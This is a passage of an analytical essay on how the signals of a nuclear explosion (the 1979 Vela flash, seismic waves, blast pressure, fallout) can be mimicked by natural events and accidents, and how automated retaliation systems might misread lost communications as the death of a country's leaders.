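Barasch calculated how much weaker lightning is than a nuclear flash. A one-kiloton explosion, very small by the standards of strategic weapons, radiates about a trillion joules in half a second, and its peak power is more than ten times US electrical generating capacity in 1979. Rare lightning strokes called superbolts emit about a billion joules of visible light. Barasch imagined an ordinary stroke followed by a superbolt that lasted far longer than any on record, and even that was about 400 times too weak at its peak to match the explosion.

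Wright and De Geer report that lightning, cosmic rays and other non-nuclear causes triggered the Vela bhangmeters hundreds of thousands of times. Analysts ruled out almost all of these events by the shape of the signal. About a hundred, depending on the definition, remained unexplained, and analysts called them the "zoo".

Sunlight reflected from the Earth is steady compared with a nuclear flash, so the Vela electronics could subtract it while monitoring for a signal. During the disputed flash of 1979, this background light was a few orders of magnitude stronger than the flash.

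Meteors are more worrying because they can release as much energy as a nuclear weapon. On 6 June 2002, a small asteroid exploded over the Mediterranean between Greece and Libya, releasing an estimated 26 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. India and Pakistan were close to war at the time. Brigadier General Simon Worden of US Space Command told Congress that year that neither country had sensors able to tell such an impact from a nuclear explosion, and that the same event over their territory could have started a nuclear war. On 15 February 2013, an asteroid released about 440 to 500 kilotons when it exploded near Chelyabinsk, in a region of Russia that contains nuclear weapons facilities.

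A bhangmeter with a complete record should easily distinguish a meteor from a nuclear explosion. A meteor brightens over a second or more and may flare several times, whereas the first peak of a nuclear flash ends within a few milliseconds. A sensor that measured only total light, or that lost part of its record, could not rely on this difference in timing.

Faults and accidents in the sensor itself are harder to list in advance. In the 1990s, two American laboratories tried to account for some of the unexplained signals by firing tiny particles at the sunshades around bhangmeters. The impacts made flashes that rose about as fast as the signals recorded in orbit and had similar peaks. According to Wright and De Geer, both groups concluded that their results supported the idea that meteoroids had struck the inside of the sunshade. Such impacts may explain many of the unexplained signals, but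 they don't easily explain why two sensors with separate sunshades sometimes triggered together.

### The Vela signal of 1979

Just before 1 a.m. GMT on 22 September 1979, the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The United States had launched the Vela satellites to check compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They had recorded 41 double flashes before this one, all from known nuclear tests (Krzyzaniak, *Double Flash*, 2019).

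Vela 6911 carried two bhangmeters of different sensitivity, about 30 cm apart. They recorded a first peak, a dip at about 5 milliseconds and a second peak at about 53 milliseconds. The handbook formula converts the time of the second peak into a yield of about 1.7 kilotons, and the separate methods of estimating the yield gave roughly consistent results. After analysts corrected for known quirks of the instruments, the two sensors' readings matched closely through the first peak but diverged during the second. The more sensitive sensor recorded a second peak clearly higher than the first, as in an explosion in the air, while the other recorded two peaks of similar height, as in an explosion at the surface.

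The White House asked eight scientists, led by Jack Ruina of MIT, to review the signal. They concluded in 1980 that it was probably not nuclear. *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980), a memo from the president's science adviser to the director of the CIA, gives their reasons: there was no persuasive corroborating evidence of an explosion, earlier non-nuclear signals had shared some of the signal's features, and the signal contained discrepancies not seen in those from confirmed explosions.

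The mismatch between the two sensors was central to the panel's analysis. If a light is far away, both sensors receive the same light, so a given reading on one should always correspond to a particular reading on the other. The panel plotted the two against each other for 12 confirmed explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded, and each followed a narrow track. The first peak of the 1979 signal fell on this track, but the second did not. An object within a few metres of the satellite could cause this, because the sensors were 30 cm apart and would have different views of it. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which then reflected sunlight into the sensors.

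A bhangmeter measures only the light that reaches its lens, so an analyst has to assume a distance to calculate the power of the source. This leaves a gap in the usual argument that a double flash identifies a nuclear explosion. In November 1979, Barasch called the nuclear signature "unmistakable" because no other source on Earth combined such power with such a duration, but an object beside the satellite needs hardly any power to produce the same reading. In one model from 1980, a sunlit fragment a millimetre across and about two metres away could reproduce both peaks, though the analysts thought this extremely unlikely because the fragment needed a very particular shape, spin, path and surface.

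The panel's members had changed their minds. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) recalls offering odds of two to one in favour of a nuclear explosion at an early CIA meeting. He turned against that view after seeing the zoo signals and the plot of one sensor's readings against the other's, and as time passed without confirming evidence. Another member told *Science* in 1980 that the panel had begun at four to one in favour and finished at four to one against.

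### What later researchers argued

Wright and De Geer published their reanalysis in 2017, using documents that the government had since declassified. Their most important finding was that a memory fault had erased the second half of every bhangmeter record on Vela 6911 from July 1972 to March 1978. By 1979, it had therefore been seven years since both sensors had recorded a confirmed explosion in full, and nobody knew how the ageing sensors would respond to the second peak of a real one. The panel's report didn't mention the fault.

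They also suggest that background light caused the mismatch. Once a bhangmeter triggered, its electronics stopped correcting for changes in background light, so those changes could affect the recording. The effect normally became visible after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel had cut off its 12 comparison tracks at the point where it began. Tests after the event showed that the effect started much earlier on Vela 6911, sometimes within 2 milliseconds. It also tended to be larger on the more sensitive sensor, which is consistent with the 1979 discrepancy.

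Their case against the meteoroid rests mainly on the satellite's shape. The satellite had solar panels on 24 of its 26 sides, and only the six panels next to the sensors could have sent debris promptly into view. Most debris from an impact on those six panels would have flown away from the sensors.

A statistical argument in the same paper is weaker. Among 83 zoo signals, 39 were faint enough to fit the 1979 flash and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If the two properties are independent, the share of zoo signals with both is (39/83) × (3/83), which is about 1.7 percent, or one in 59. Wright and De Geer give the rate as about one in 5,000, so they seem to have divided by 83 an extra time. Their better argument is that they found no zoo signal in which both sensors recorded a double peak with the right timing and brightness for a nuclear explosion.

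Evidence from outside the satellite has strengthened the case for a nuclear explosion without settling it. In the companion paper *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) argue that radioactive iodine in Australian sheep and sounds recorded under water are consistent with a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. The US Naval Research Laboratory had reached a similar view from the underwater sound in 1980, but its 300-page report was issued after the panel had finished and remained classified. *On the Effects of a Nuclear Explosion on Stratospheric Ozone* (2022) reports a trace of the shock wave in satellite ozone data, but it assumes that the explosion took place, so its evidence is less independent than it looks.

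### Where the dispute stands

Some of the disagreement may have been political. If Israel had carried out a test, perhaps with South African help, confirming it would have been awkward for President Jimmy Carter, who had just brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) quotes a senior defence intelligence official who called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Garwin insists that the panel's members would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

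Surviving panel members, former officials and critics met in Washington in November 2019 but did not agree on whether the 1979 VELA signal came from a nuclear test. Cohen and Burr report in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that the CIA had once assessed the probability of a test as "90% plus". At the meeting, panel member Richard Muller put it "as close to zero as it gets". Participants also disagreed about how often non-nuclear events produced double-peaked signals. Muller remembered learning that such signals were common, while De Geer cited a Los Alamos report of only one non-nuclear case before 1979. The published evidence now favours a nuclear test, mainly because the background-light explanation attributes the mismatch between the satellite's two light sensors to a fault that engineers observed on that satellite.

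A retaliation system would have had minutes to classify the same recording. A program that looked for a double flash with consistent yield estimates would have accepted it, unless the program also required the two sensors to agree through the second peak. The designer would have needed recent recordings of real explosions from that satellite to choose sensibly between those rules, and the memory fault had erased them.

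The 1979 Vela signal was unusually hard to interpret, though. The flash was faint and over a remote ocean, only one satellite recorded it, and that satellite's electromagnetic-pulse sensor had already failed. Dozens of large warheads exploding across a country would be much harder to dispute. The Vela signal is much more relevant to the risks of a rule that acts on a single explosion, or of a count that one doubtful reading could push over its threshold.

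Press told the CIA director that if the satellite had been wrong, it had at least "failed safe" by raising a false alarm rather than missing a test. The memo advised the agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough that they would still get occasional false alarms. That is good advice for policing a test ban, where a false alarm leads to an investigation. If a retaliation system used sensors with the same settings, their false alarms would count towards a launch order.

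## Ground shock, air pressure and radiation

Besides light, the Soviet witnesses mentioned ground shock, radiation and overpressure (the rise in air pressure from a blast wave). These signals mostly arrive after the flash, and common events other than a nuclear explosion can produce signals similar to each of them.

The engineers who design the locks inside nuclear warheads have an easier version of this problem because they can choose the signal. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, an American warhead stays locked until it receives a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. The engineers choose patterns that lightning and static electricity do not produce, aiming for a chance of accidental unlocking by a natural source far below one in a million. A retaliation system's sensors have to rely on whatever a nuclear explosion gives off, some of which earthquakes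 and burning ammunition depots also produce.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

A seismometer measures ground movement. Explosions and earthquakes both send out several kinds of wave. P waves arrive first, squeezing and stretching the rock along their direction of travel. S waves arrive next and shake the rock from side to side, followed by surface waves, which roll along the top of the crust. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*, give travel times measured from tests on those Arctic islands. By their equations, the first P wave reaches a station 100 km away in about 16 seconds and the surface waves in about 30. A seismic alarm can therefore be quick, but identifying its cause usually takes longer.

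The classic test for telling an underground explosion from an earthquake compares two magnitudes. Seismologists calculate the *body-wave magnitude*, *m*b, from P waves with a period of about one second, and the *surface-wave magnitude*, *M*s, from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so a difference of one unit is a tenfold difference in wave size. In the 1960s seismologists noticed that underground explosions usually have a lower *M*s than earthquakes with the same *m*b, as Bowers and Selby (2009) explain in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Part of the reason is that an explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake shears it along a fault, which makes stronger S waves and surface waves.

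The *m*b:*M*s criterion is a rule of thumb whose theory is incomplete. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) points out that North Korea's first three announced tests had a higher *M*s than other explosions of similar *m*b, which made them look more like earthquakes. Some earthquakes also produce weak surface waves and so resemble explosions, and tremors in mines resemble explosions on many of the usual tests.

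Small events often have surface waves too faint to measure, so seismologists compare P and S waves at high frequencies instead. Explosions tend to have relatively strong P waves. Depth can also help rule out an explosion, because nobody can bury a bomb 10 km down. But depth estimates are unreliable for shallow sources, and an experimental depth test at the international data centre in Vienna ruled out only about 15 percent of the events it screened.

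Bowers and Selby estimate that the world has about 7,000 earthquakes a year of *m*b 4 or more and over 60,000 of *m*b 3 or more, so even a rare kind of misleading earthquake will occur regularly. They are still fairly optimistic about test-ban monitoring, because "intelligent and original application of complementary methods" usually identifies the source. A seismologist with time to think can work this way, but the methods in a trigger condition have to be fixed in advance.

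### Yield, magnitude and bursts in the air

Yield is the energy of an explosion, and a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. For underground explosions in hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote the relation

*m*b = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A 10-kiloton explosion then has a magnitude of 5.2. The corresponding relation for the Nevada test site is *m*b = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ *Y*, which gives 4.7 for the same explosion. If a seismologist records a magnitude of 5.0 and wants to know the yield, the first equation gives about 5 kilotons and the second about 22. The difference comes from the rock.

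These equations, and most of the methods for separating explosions from earthquakes, come from underground tests. An attacker's warheads would explode in the air or at the surface, where much less of the energy enters the ground. *Features of the Wave Pattern of Historical Atmospheric Nuclear Explosions*, by Berezina, Sokolova and colleagues, uses old Central Asian seismograms and reports a magnitude of only 2.8 for a 12-kiloton explosion 660 metres above Semipalatinsk in 1962. The Semipalatinsk equation gives 5.3 for an underground explosion of that yield. The two magnitude scales are not identical, but the difference corresponds to ground waves a few hundred times smaller for the explosion in the air.

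The largest bomb ever exploded shows the same effect. The Soviet Union set it off about 4 km above Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961, with an official yield of 50 megatons. It broke windows up to 900 km away, but its body-wave magnitude was only 5.0 to 5.25, about what the Semipalatinsk equation predicts for an underground explosion of 5 to 12 kilotons. The USGS's *M 5.8 Nuclear Explosion* now lists the event at 5.8 on a different scale, but that is still small for a bomb of this yield.

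A straight line between these two airbursts gives a magnitude of about 3.7 for a 300-kiloton warhead. This is a crude estimate from two explosions at different sites and heights, measured on different scales. If it is roughly right, a strategic warhead exploding in the air shakes the ground about as much as an earthquake of a size that occurs more than 20,000 times a year worldwide.

A program trained on underground tests could also easily mistake a real attack for an earthquake. Berezina and colleagues found that airbursts typically produced strong surface waves, an unclear first P wave and S waves larger than the P waves, all features that seismologists associate with earthquakes. The relative size of the S and P waves also depends on where the station is. At one station about 170 km from the Semipalatinsk explosions, even the underground ones had S waves larger than their P waves.

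A designer could put seismometers close to likely targets, where the shaking would be much stronger, and have the program monitor those places. A warhead that exploded at the surface to destroy a silo would also shake the ground more than one that exploded high in the air. Both would make an attack easier to detect, but the designer would have few good examples for setting the thresholds. As Berezina and colleagues note, most airbursts took place before 1963, when the world had few sensitive seismic stations, and few records survive.

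### The Kara Sea event of August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers picked up an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, where Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments that month. CIA analysts told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. The United States questioned Russia, which denied the claim and demanded an apology.

Richards and Kim (1997) thought the event was clearly an earthquake. It had happened under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, where the water is about 400 metres deep. A prototype international data centre had automatically located it there about an hour afterwards. A station in northern Finland recorded P waves that were weak compared with the S waves, as in an earthquake. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes but not after small nuclear tests.

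But Ringdal et al. (1998), at the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, could not confidently classify the event. They found that the ratio of P to S waves seemed to vary with event size, which makes it risky to compare a small tremor with much larger explosions. The event's depth was also uncertain, and in *Comparison of location procedures*, Schweitzer and Kennett (2002) were still asking whether it could have been an underwater explosion.

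A CIA-convened panel concluded in November that the seismic event near the Russian test site was almost certainly not nuclear, but would not say whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that the government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, although many seismologists already agreed that the event was an earthquake. Its location makes an earthquake much more likely than an explosion.

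In this case the automatic location was right and officials were slow to accept it, which lends some support to automation. But the location was informative only because the event was at sea. On land, a program would have needed the wave comparison, and the best-placed array in the official network, in northern Norway, was out of service that day. Seismologists had to find a substitute station outside the network.

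A threshold high enough to exclude every event as small as this one would also exclude the ground shock from some nuclear weapons, because the 12-kiloton airburst of 1962 was even smaller.

### Air pressure and the cube-root law

A blast wave reaches a sensor as a sudden jump in air pressure, followed by a slower fall. It travels faster than sound near the explosion but slows to about the speed of sound farther out, so it takes almost five minutes to cover 100 km.

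The size of the jump alone reveals little about the explosion, because a small charge nearby can produce the same jump as a large one far away. The handbook by Glasstone and Dolan gives the rule for comparing them. Two explosions with yields *W*₁ and *W*₂ produce the same peak pressure at distances *R*₁ and *R*₂ if

*R*₁ / *R*₂ = (*W*₁ / *W*₂)^(1/3)

The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume. A thousand times as much energy fills a thousand times the volume at the same density, and a sphere of that volume has ten times the radius. One tonne of explosive at 50 metres therefore gives about the same peak pressure as one kiloton at 500 metres. A lorry bomb outside a command post could register as strongly as a small nuclear weapon several streets away.

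The kiloton's blast wave is ten times the size of the one-tonne charge's in every dimension, including thickness, so it takes ten times as long to pass. If the pressure from the one-tonne charge stays above normal for 40 milliseconds, the pressure from the kiloton stays up for about 400. A sensor that records both peak pressure and duration can therefore distinguish the two explosions, and a program can use both measurements to estimate the yield and distance. The program can check the distance against the arrival times at several sensors in known positions.

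A blast wave alone does not show that an explosion is nuclear. About half the energy of a nuclear airburst goes into the blast, so a one-kiloton weapon makes a pressure pulse much like that of 500 tonnes of TNT. The pulse's duration can help distinguish them, because conventional explosions rarely exceed a kiloton or so, while many strategic warheads have yields of hundreds of kilotons. At the same peak pressure, the pulse from a 300-kiloton weapon lasts nearly seven times as long as the pulse from a one-kiloton weapon. A designer could require a pulse longer than an exploding ammunition depot is likely to produce, but the system would then miss small nuclear weapons.

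Weather makes the calculation unreliable at long range. After an explosion at Camp Minden in the United States on 16 October 2012, sensors 1,482 km away in southern Florida detected the pressure wave. *An Analysis of Air-to-Ground Coupled Seismic Arrivals* attributes this partly to a layer of the upper atmosphere that channelled the sound eastwards. A station at the same distance in another direction might have recorded nothing.

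The air wave also shook the ground enough to register on seismometers more than 1,000 km east of Camp Minden. Sonic booms, thunder and meteors can shake the ground this way too, according to *Characteristics, relationships and precision of direct acoustic-to-seismic coupling measurements from local explosions* (2022). A pressure reading and a seismic reading from the same place may therefore both come from a single air wave.

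### Industrial and munitions explosions

Khalturin and colleagues estimated in the 1990s that mining and construction companies set off a few hundred explosions a year using more than a kiloton of explosive each, and thousands more using between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. If these shook the ground as efficiently as underground nuclear tests, seismologists would record hundreds of them a year above magnitude 4.5. They actually detect about a hundredth of that number. Blasting crews usually fire many small charges in sequence, which breaks rock well but typically produces a seismic magnitude 1.5 to 2 units lower than a single buried charge of the same total size would.

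Accidental explosions and attacks do not follow the practices used in controlled blasting. Ammunition stores matter most for a retaliation system because they are military targets, are often near other military targets, and explode during wars.

In mid-May 1984, missiles exploded at the main naval missile store of the Soviet Northern Fleet, at Severomorsk near Murmansk. TIME's *Soviet Union* reported that Western analysts first thought a nuclear bomb had gone off, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet ammunition depot reported destroyed in blast* reported the same mistake by US authorities. Both stories relied on unnamed intelligence officials, possibly the same ones, so the mistake is probable but not certain. The analysts corrected it with satellite photographs and other intelligence. The CIA's *The Severomorsk Explosion and the Soviet Resupply Effort* (1985) mentions two of the clues,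 neither of which is available in the first hour after an explosion. The clean-up began within days, and the photographs showed no decontamination equipment.

The explosion in the port of Beirut on 4 August 2020 occurred where about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate had been stored. Most estimates of its yield fall between half a kiloton and a little over one kiloton, which overlaps with the yields of the smallest nuclear weapons. The US Geological Survey recorded a magnitude of 3.3, about one unit less than the Semipalatinsk equation gives for a half-kiloton underground explosion. Putting 3.3 directly into that equation would give a yield of about 30 tonnes.

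The explosions at the Toropets depot in western Russia are the most relevant recent case, because a nuclear-armed country was under attack at the time. Ukrainian drones struck the depot on the night of 17 to 18 September 2024. It held more than 30,000 tonnes of ordnance, according to a British Ministry of Defence update in the Kyiv Post. Residents quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Seismic event* (2024) said the explosions felt like a major earthquake, and the Romanian institute NIEP (2024) detected them on its own stations.

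*17 “earthquakes” shake Russian Tver Oblast* (Euromaidan Press) reports that NORSAR counted 17 seismic events near the depot in five and a half hours, the strongest of magnitude 2.5. GZERO Media's *Ukraine’s drones trigger a major blast inside Russia* (2024) gives a magnitude of 3.2. Both magnitudes are far too small for 30,000 tonnes of explosive detonating at once. Much of the ordnance's weight is metal casing, and the stores evidently exploded in stages. Satellite images showed at least 60 covered warehouses, each with room for up to 240 tonnes.

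The two published magnitudes for the strongest Toropets explosion lie on either side of 2.8, the magnitude of the 12-kiloton airburst of 1962. The scales differ, but a seismic threshold low enough to detect that airburst could well have detected the Toropets explosion too. A system that required several detonations would have had 17 seismic events to count. Multiple explosions are good evidence against the accidental detonation of a single warhead, but an ammunition depot can easily produce them.

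Better seismic analysis would not remove this problem because, as Bowers and Selby point out, seismology alone cannot tell a single underground nuclear explosion from a chemical one. It can show that an event was an explosion. Alimov's *Seismic diagnostics and analysis of the consequences of a chemical explosion* does this for a 2023 chemical explosion in Tashkent, based on its strong P waves. To tell whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, investigators need radioactive material.

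### Radiation

A nuclear explosion produces radiation in two stages. The first consists of gamma rays and neutrons, which are released within a minute, most of them almost at once. The air absorbs them within a few kilometres, so a detector close enough to measure them has only seconds before the blast wave arrives.

The second stage is fallout. If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporises soil, and rising air carries the material up with the radioactive remains of the bomb, as *Shock Effects of Surface and Subsurface Bursts* describes. The heaviest particles come down nearby within minutes. The wind carries the rest, so the time they take to reach a detector is roughly its distance divided by the wind speed. In a 40 km/h wind, fallout takes about two and a half hours to reach a detector 100 km downwind, and a detector upwind may never register any.

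A fireball that does not touch the ground produces little local fallout, so radiation detectors around a city could register nothing after a real nuclear attack on it. If the trigger condition requires fallout, the system may fail to activate, or at least be delayed by hours, during which its other components have to survive.

Strong fallout is hard to confuse with ordinary background radiation. An hour after a 32-kiloton surface test on Novaya Zemlya in September 1957, the gamma radiation near the centre was still 40,000 roentgens per hour, according to the Novaya Zemlya review by Khalturin and colleagues. The review compares this with a permissible dose of 2 roentgens per year. A person standing there would have received that dose in about a fifth of a second.

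But a reactor accident can produce readings of similar strength over a small area. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and by common estimates the radiation in the worst parts of the building reached about 20,000 roentgens per hour. A detector that measured only intensity would have given a reading consistent with a nuclear weapon. Perimeter had entered service a little over a year earlier, but nobody had reason to arm it that night, and one explosion would not have satisfied a rule that required several.

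Sweden detected the accident from more than 1,000 km away. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear power station sounded when a worker walked past, and the staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Other stations also found raised levels. Swedish scientists used the wind direction and the mixture of radioactive isotopes to trace the material to a reactor in the Soviet Union, whose government admitted the accident that evening. The readings correctly showed nuclear material, but the first alarm in Sweden came about two days after the explosion.

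The isotopes were decisive because reactors and bombs leave different mixtures. Caesium-134, for example, builds up in reactor fuel over months, but a bomb produces hardly any. Radiation from fresh bomb fallout also fades faster than radiation from reactor material, because much of the short-lived content in reactor material has already decayed. Fallout radiation drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so a reading of 1,000 units after one hour should be about 100 after seven hours. Both methods work well, but isotope analysis needs a sample and suitable equipment, and the decay test needs hours of readings.

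In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106. The levels were harmless, and the cloud contained almost nothing else radioactive. A nuclear explosion or a damaged reactor would have released many isotopes, so scientists suspected a plant that processes spent fuel. Wind calculations pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia operates such a plant, Mayak. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. A detector that could identify isotopes would have provided enough information to rule out an attack at once, while a simple radiation counter would have measured only the level.

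Even isotope evidence can mislead when the amounts are tiny. A Swedish scientist argued in 2012 that radioactive particles collected in 2010 showed at least two small North Korean nuclear explosions. *2010 Korea bomb 'tests' probably false alarms, says study* (2012) reports that Schaff and colleagues searched the records of a Chinese seismic station and found no sign of the explosions. Zhang and Wen later identified a magnitude 1.5 tremor on 12 May 2010 as a nuclear test. *North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake* (2016) reports that seismologists at Columbia University then compared the tremor's P and S waves and concluded that it was probably an earthquake.

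A single accident can also produce all the signals in this section. In August 2019, an explosion near a missile test site at Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five nuclear scientists. Some American officials and experts thought that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. NORSAR's chief executive said that seismic readings suggested an explosion on the ground or water, and that an air-pressure sensor pointed to a second explosion two hours later, at the time of a reported rise in radiation. The Arms Control Association reports that the regional governor denied the second explosion. Whether or not it happened, the site produced ground shock, a pressure wave and radiation within hours, without an attack.

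### The indicators compared

The times in the table are for a sensor 100 km from the explosion, except where it says otherwise.

| Indicator | Time to signal | Main mimics | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double flash | About a second or less, for a sensor with a clear view | Lightning, meteors, particles hitting a satellite | Timing of the two peaks; total power; agreement between separate sensors |
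| Ground shock | About 16 seconds for P waves and 30 for surface waves | Earthquakes, mine tremors, industrial blasts, munitions explosions | Location and depth; P waves compared with S and surface waves; for chemical explosions, evidence from other indicators |
| Air pressure | About 5 minutes | Nearby conventional bombs, munitions and industrial explosions, sonic booms, meteors | Duration as well as peak pressure; arrival times at several sensors; for large chemical explosions, light or radiation |
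| Immediate radiation | Almost instant, but only within a few kilometres | Detector faults, accidents with nuclear material | Simultaneous flash; agreement between separate detectors |
| Fallout | Hours, depending on the wind; possibly never | Reactor accidents, releases from fuel-processing plants, accidents with nuclear-powered weapons | Mixture of isotopes; rate of decay; tracing the wind back to the source |

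## Loss of communications as evidence that leaders are dead

Sensors can detect the light, ground shock and radiation from a nuclear explosion, but they can't detect whether a country's leaders are dead. A pressure sensor beside a command bunker can show that a weapon hit the bunker, but not who was inside. Designers therefore have to rely on missing messages. The leaders or their staff send messages at regular intervals, and the system treats a long enough gap as evidence that nobody is left to send them.

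### Acting on a missing signal

Engineers call this arrangement a dead man's switch. On some trains the driver must hold down a pedal, and if the driver collapses, the pedal rises and the brakes come on. In a well-designed switch, a broken spring or a cut wire also applies the brakes. Railways accept this because a false alarm only delays a train. An automated retaliation system applies the same logic to a launch order. A cut cable, a flat battery, a wrongly typed code and a dead president all leave the receiver without a valid message, so every fault in the channel moves the system closer to launching.

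The Bomb Alarm System of the 1960s treated the loss of a sensor's normal tone as a fault, not as evidence of an attack. To report an explosion, the sensor had to send two special tones. The network still made errors, and *DEFCON Diaries* (Chiles, 2014) says it falsely reported explosions in Arizona and South Carolina during the 1965 blackout. But the design offered some protection, because it takes a rather specific fault to produce a false signal, while almost any fault can stop a real one.

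The US Air Force also chose the opposite default for its bombers. Ashton Carter (1985) explains in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that crews who took off on warning would fly north, wait at assigned places, and return to base if they received no order to continue. Time magazine, comparing a thriller's plot with real procedure, likewise reported that the planes would turn back if communications failed for any reason. An enemy could therefore stop the bombers by destroying the transmitters. Soviet designers wanted to remove that weakness, but when a system acts on silence, every ordinary communications fault makes retaliation more likely instead of preventing it.

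American orders to human commanders once came close to a dead man's switch. Burr (2012) reports in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that, until October 1968, secret standing instructions code-named Furtherance called for a full nuclear response if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response would have struck both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which was responsible, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. According to notes from a White House briefing in March 1964, commanders who were "unable to get President" were to turn to the vice-president and then to the defence secretary. That wording applies whether the president was dead or his telephone had failed.

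Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous", and Johnson approved new instructions the next day. Commanders could now order a limited response against the country responsible, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The published changes cover the size and target of the response, but not how a commander should establish that the president was dead.

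### Four states that produce the same silence

When valid messages stop arriving, at least four things may have happened:

- The leaders are dead.
- The leaders are alive, but the links between them and the system have failed.
- The leaders are alive and able to send messages, but have chosen not to.
- The messages still reach the site, but the receiver or the computer behind it is broken.

If a nuclear attack has taken place, the first state is the one the system exists for, and the last two call for no action. The second is harder because decapitation includes leaders whom an attack has cut off for good, and the system cannot distinguish them from a leader who has been out of contact for 20 minutes and may be about to return with an order to hold fire.

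The clearest case of a living leader out of contact is the Soviet coup of August 1991. On 18 August, senior officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms sent a delegation to his holiday house in Crimea and cut the telephone lines there. The officers who carried his Cheget terminal also lost their connection. Gorbachev was unharmed but was out of contact for about three days. The delegation included Oleg Baklanov, who, according to Surikov, had approved the automatic trigger that the General Staff later rejected.

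No nuclear weapon exploded during the coup, so the coup could not have met Perimeter's conditions. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also had their own terminals, but the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters. A system that checked for messages from the top of the command chain might have kept receiving them from people who had just overthrown the person entitled to decide. Regular messages show that somebody has the equipment and the codes, but a designer has to assume that this person is authorised to use them.

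A nuclear attack would cut off many surviving leaders, at least for a time. Carter describes how explosions could sever telephone lines, high-altitude bursts could disrupt satellite signals, and extra electrons in the upper atmosphere could absorb the high-frequency radio waves that normally bounce back to Earth. The system would probably lose contact whether or not the leaders had survived, so silence in the first minutes after an attack is poor evidence about whether the country will have a functioning leader an hour later.

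Leaders can also lose communications while escaping an attack. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* quotes a 1978 finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that a president who was in Washington when an attack began could command the forces until the warheads arrived or try to escape and survive, "but not both". On that assessment, a president who chose to escape would have been silent while the warheads were on their way.

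Leaders might also stay silent to avoid revealing where they are. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, the US Navy studied whether it could convert a Polaris missile submarine into a national command post. According to the conclusions printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980 Volume IV National Security Policy*, the conversion was feasible, but the submarine's survival depended on staying hidden, and connecting it to the warning networks would have given away its position. A president on board would have had a good reason not to transmit.

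Leaders who had decided against retaliation would have to keep sending messages, because the system would treat their silence as a sign of death.

A broken receiver is the easiest of the four to detect. Engineers can feed a test signal into it every few minutes, install several receivers at different sites, or check that it still picks up unrelated broadcasts. British missile submarines reportedly use a version of the last method. Before the commander opens the prime minister's sealed instructions, the crew checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. If they can hear it, the receiver is working and Britain has probably not suffered a massive attack. The check is less useful if the broadcasts have stopped, since a power cut or a damaged transmitter could also be the cause.

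### Outages that resembled an attack

The United States briefly faced a version of this problem on 24 November 1961, while tension over Berlin was high. At about 5 a.m., a signal board at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska showed trouble with the two radar stations then watching for missiles over the Arctic. The officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), the first public account, reports that neither an attack nor a technical failure seemed likely to them. Intelligence had found no Soviet preparations for an attack, but the duplicate circuits were supposed to make such a failure impossible.

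General Thomas Power, the head of the command, ordered the bombers on alert to move to the runways and prepare for take-off. The lines came back after just over four minutes.

The engineers had deliberately separated the routes. The Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes two from the Alaskan radar. One was a chain of microwave relays through Canada, and the other was an undersea cable to Washington State followed by commercial telephone lines through California. But both ended at Colorado Springs, and Fryklund found that the backup lines from there "all ran together at one point". Chiles attributes the failure to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near the city, while other accounts attribute it to an overheated motor at the relay station. The exact cause matters little for a trigger condition, because in either case one small fault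 cut off channels that the designers had counted as separate.

While the lines were down, Power's staff used short-wave radio to find out whether an attack had happened, and the crew of a bomber flying near the Greenland radar confirmed that the radar was intact. Power's order was also reversible, since the bombers needed a further order before they could attack. A timer connected to the dead lines would have had neither advantage, and with a three-minute limit it would have expired.

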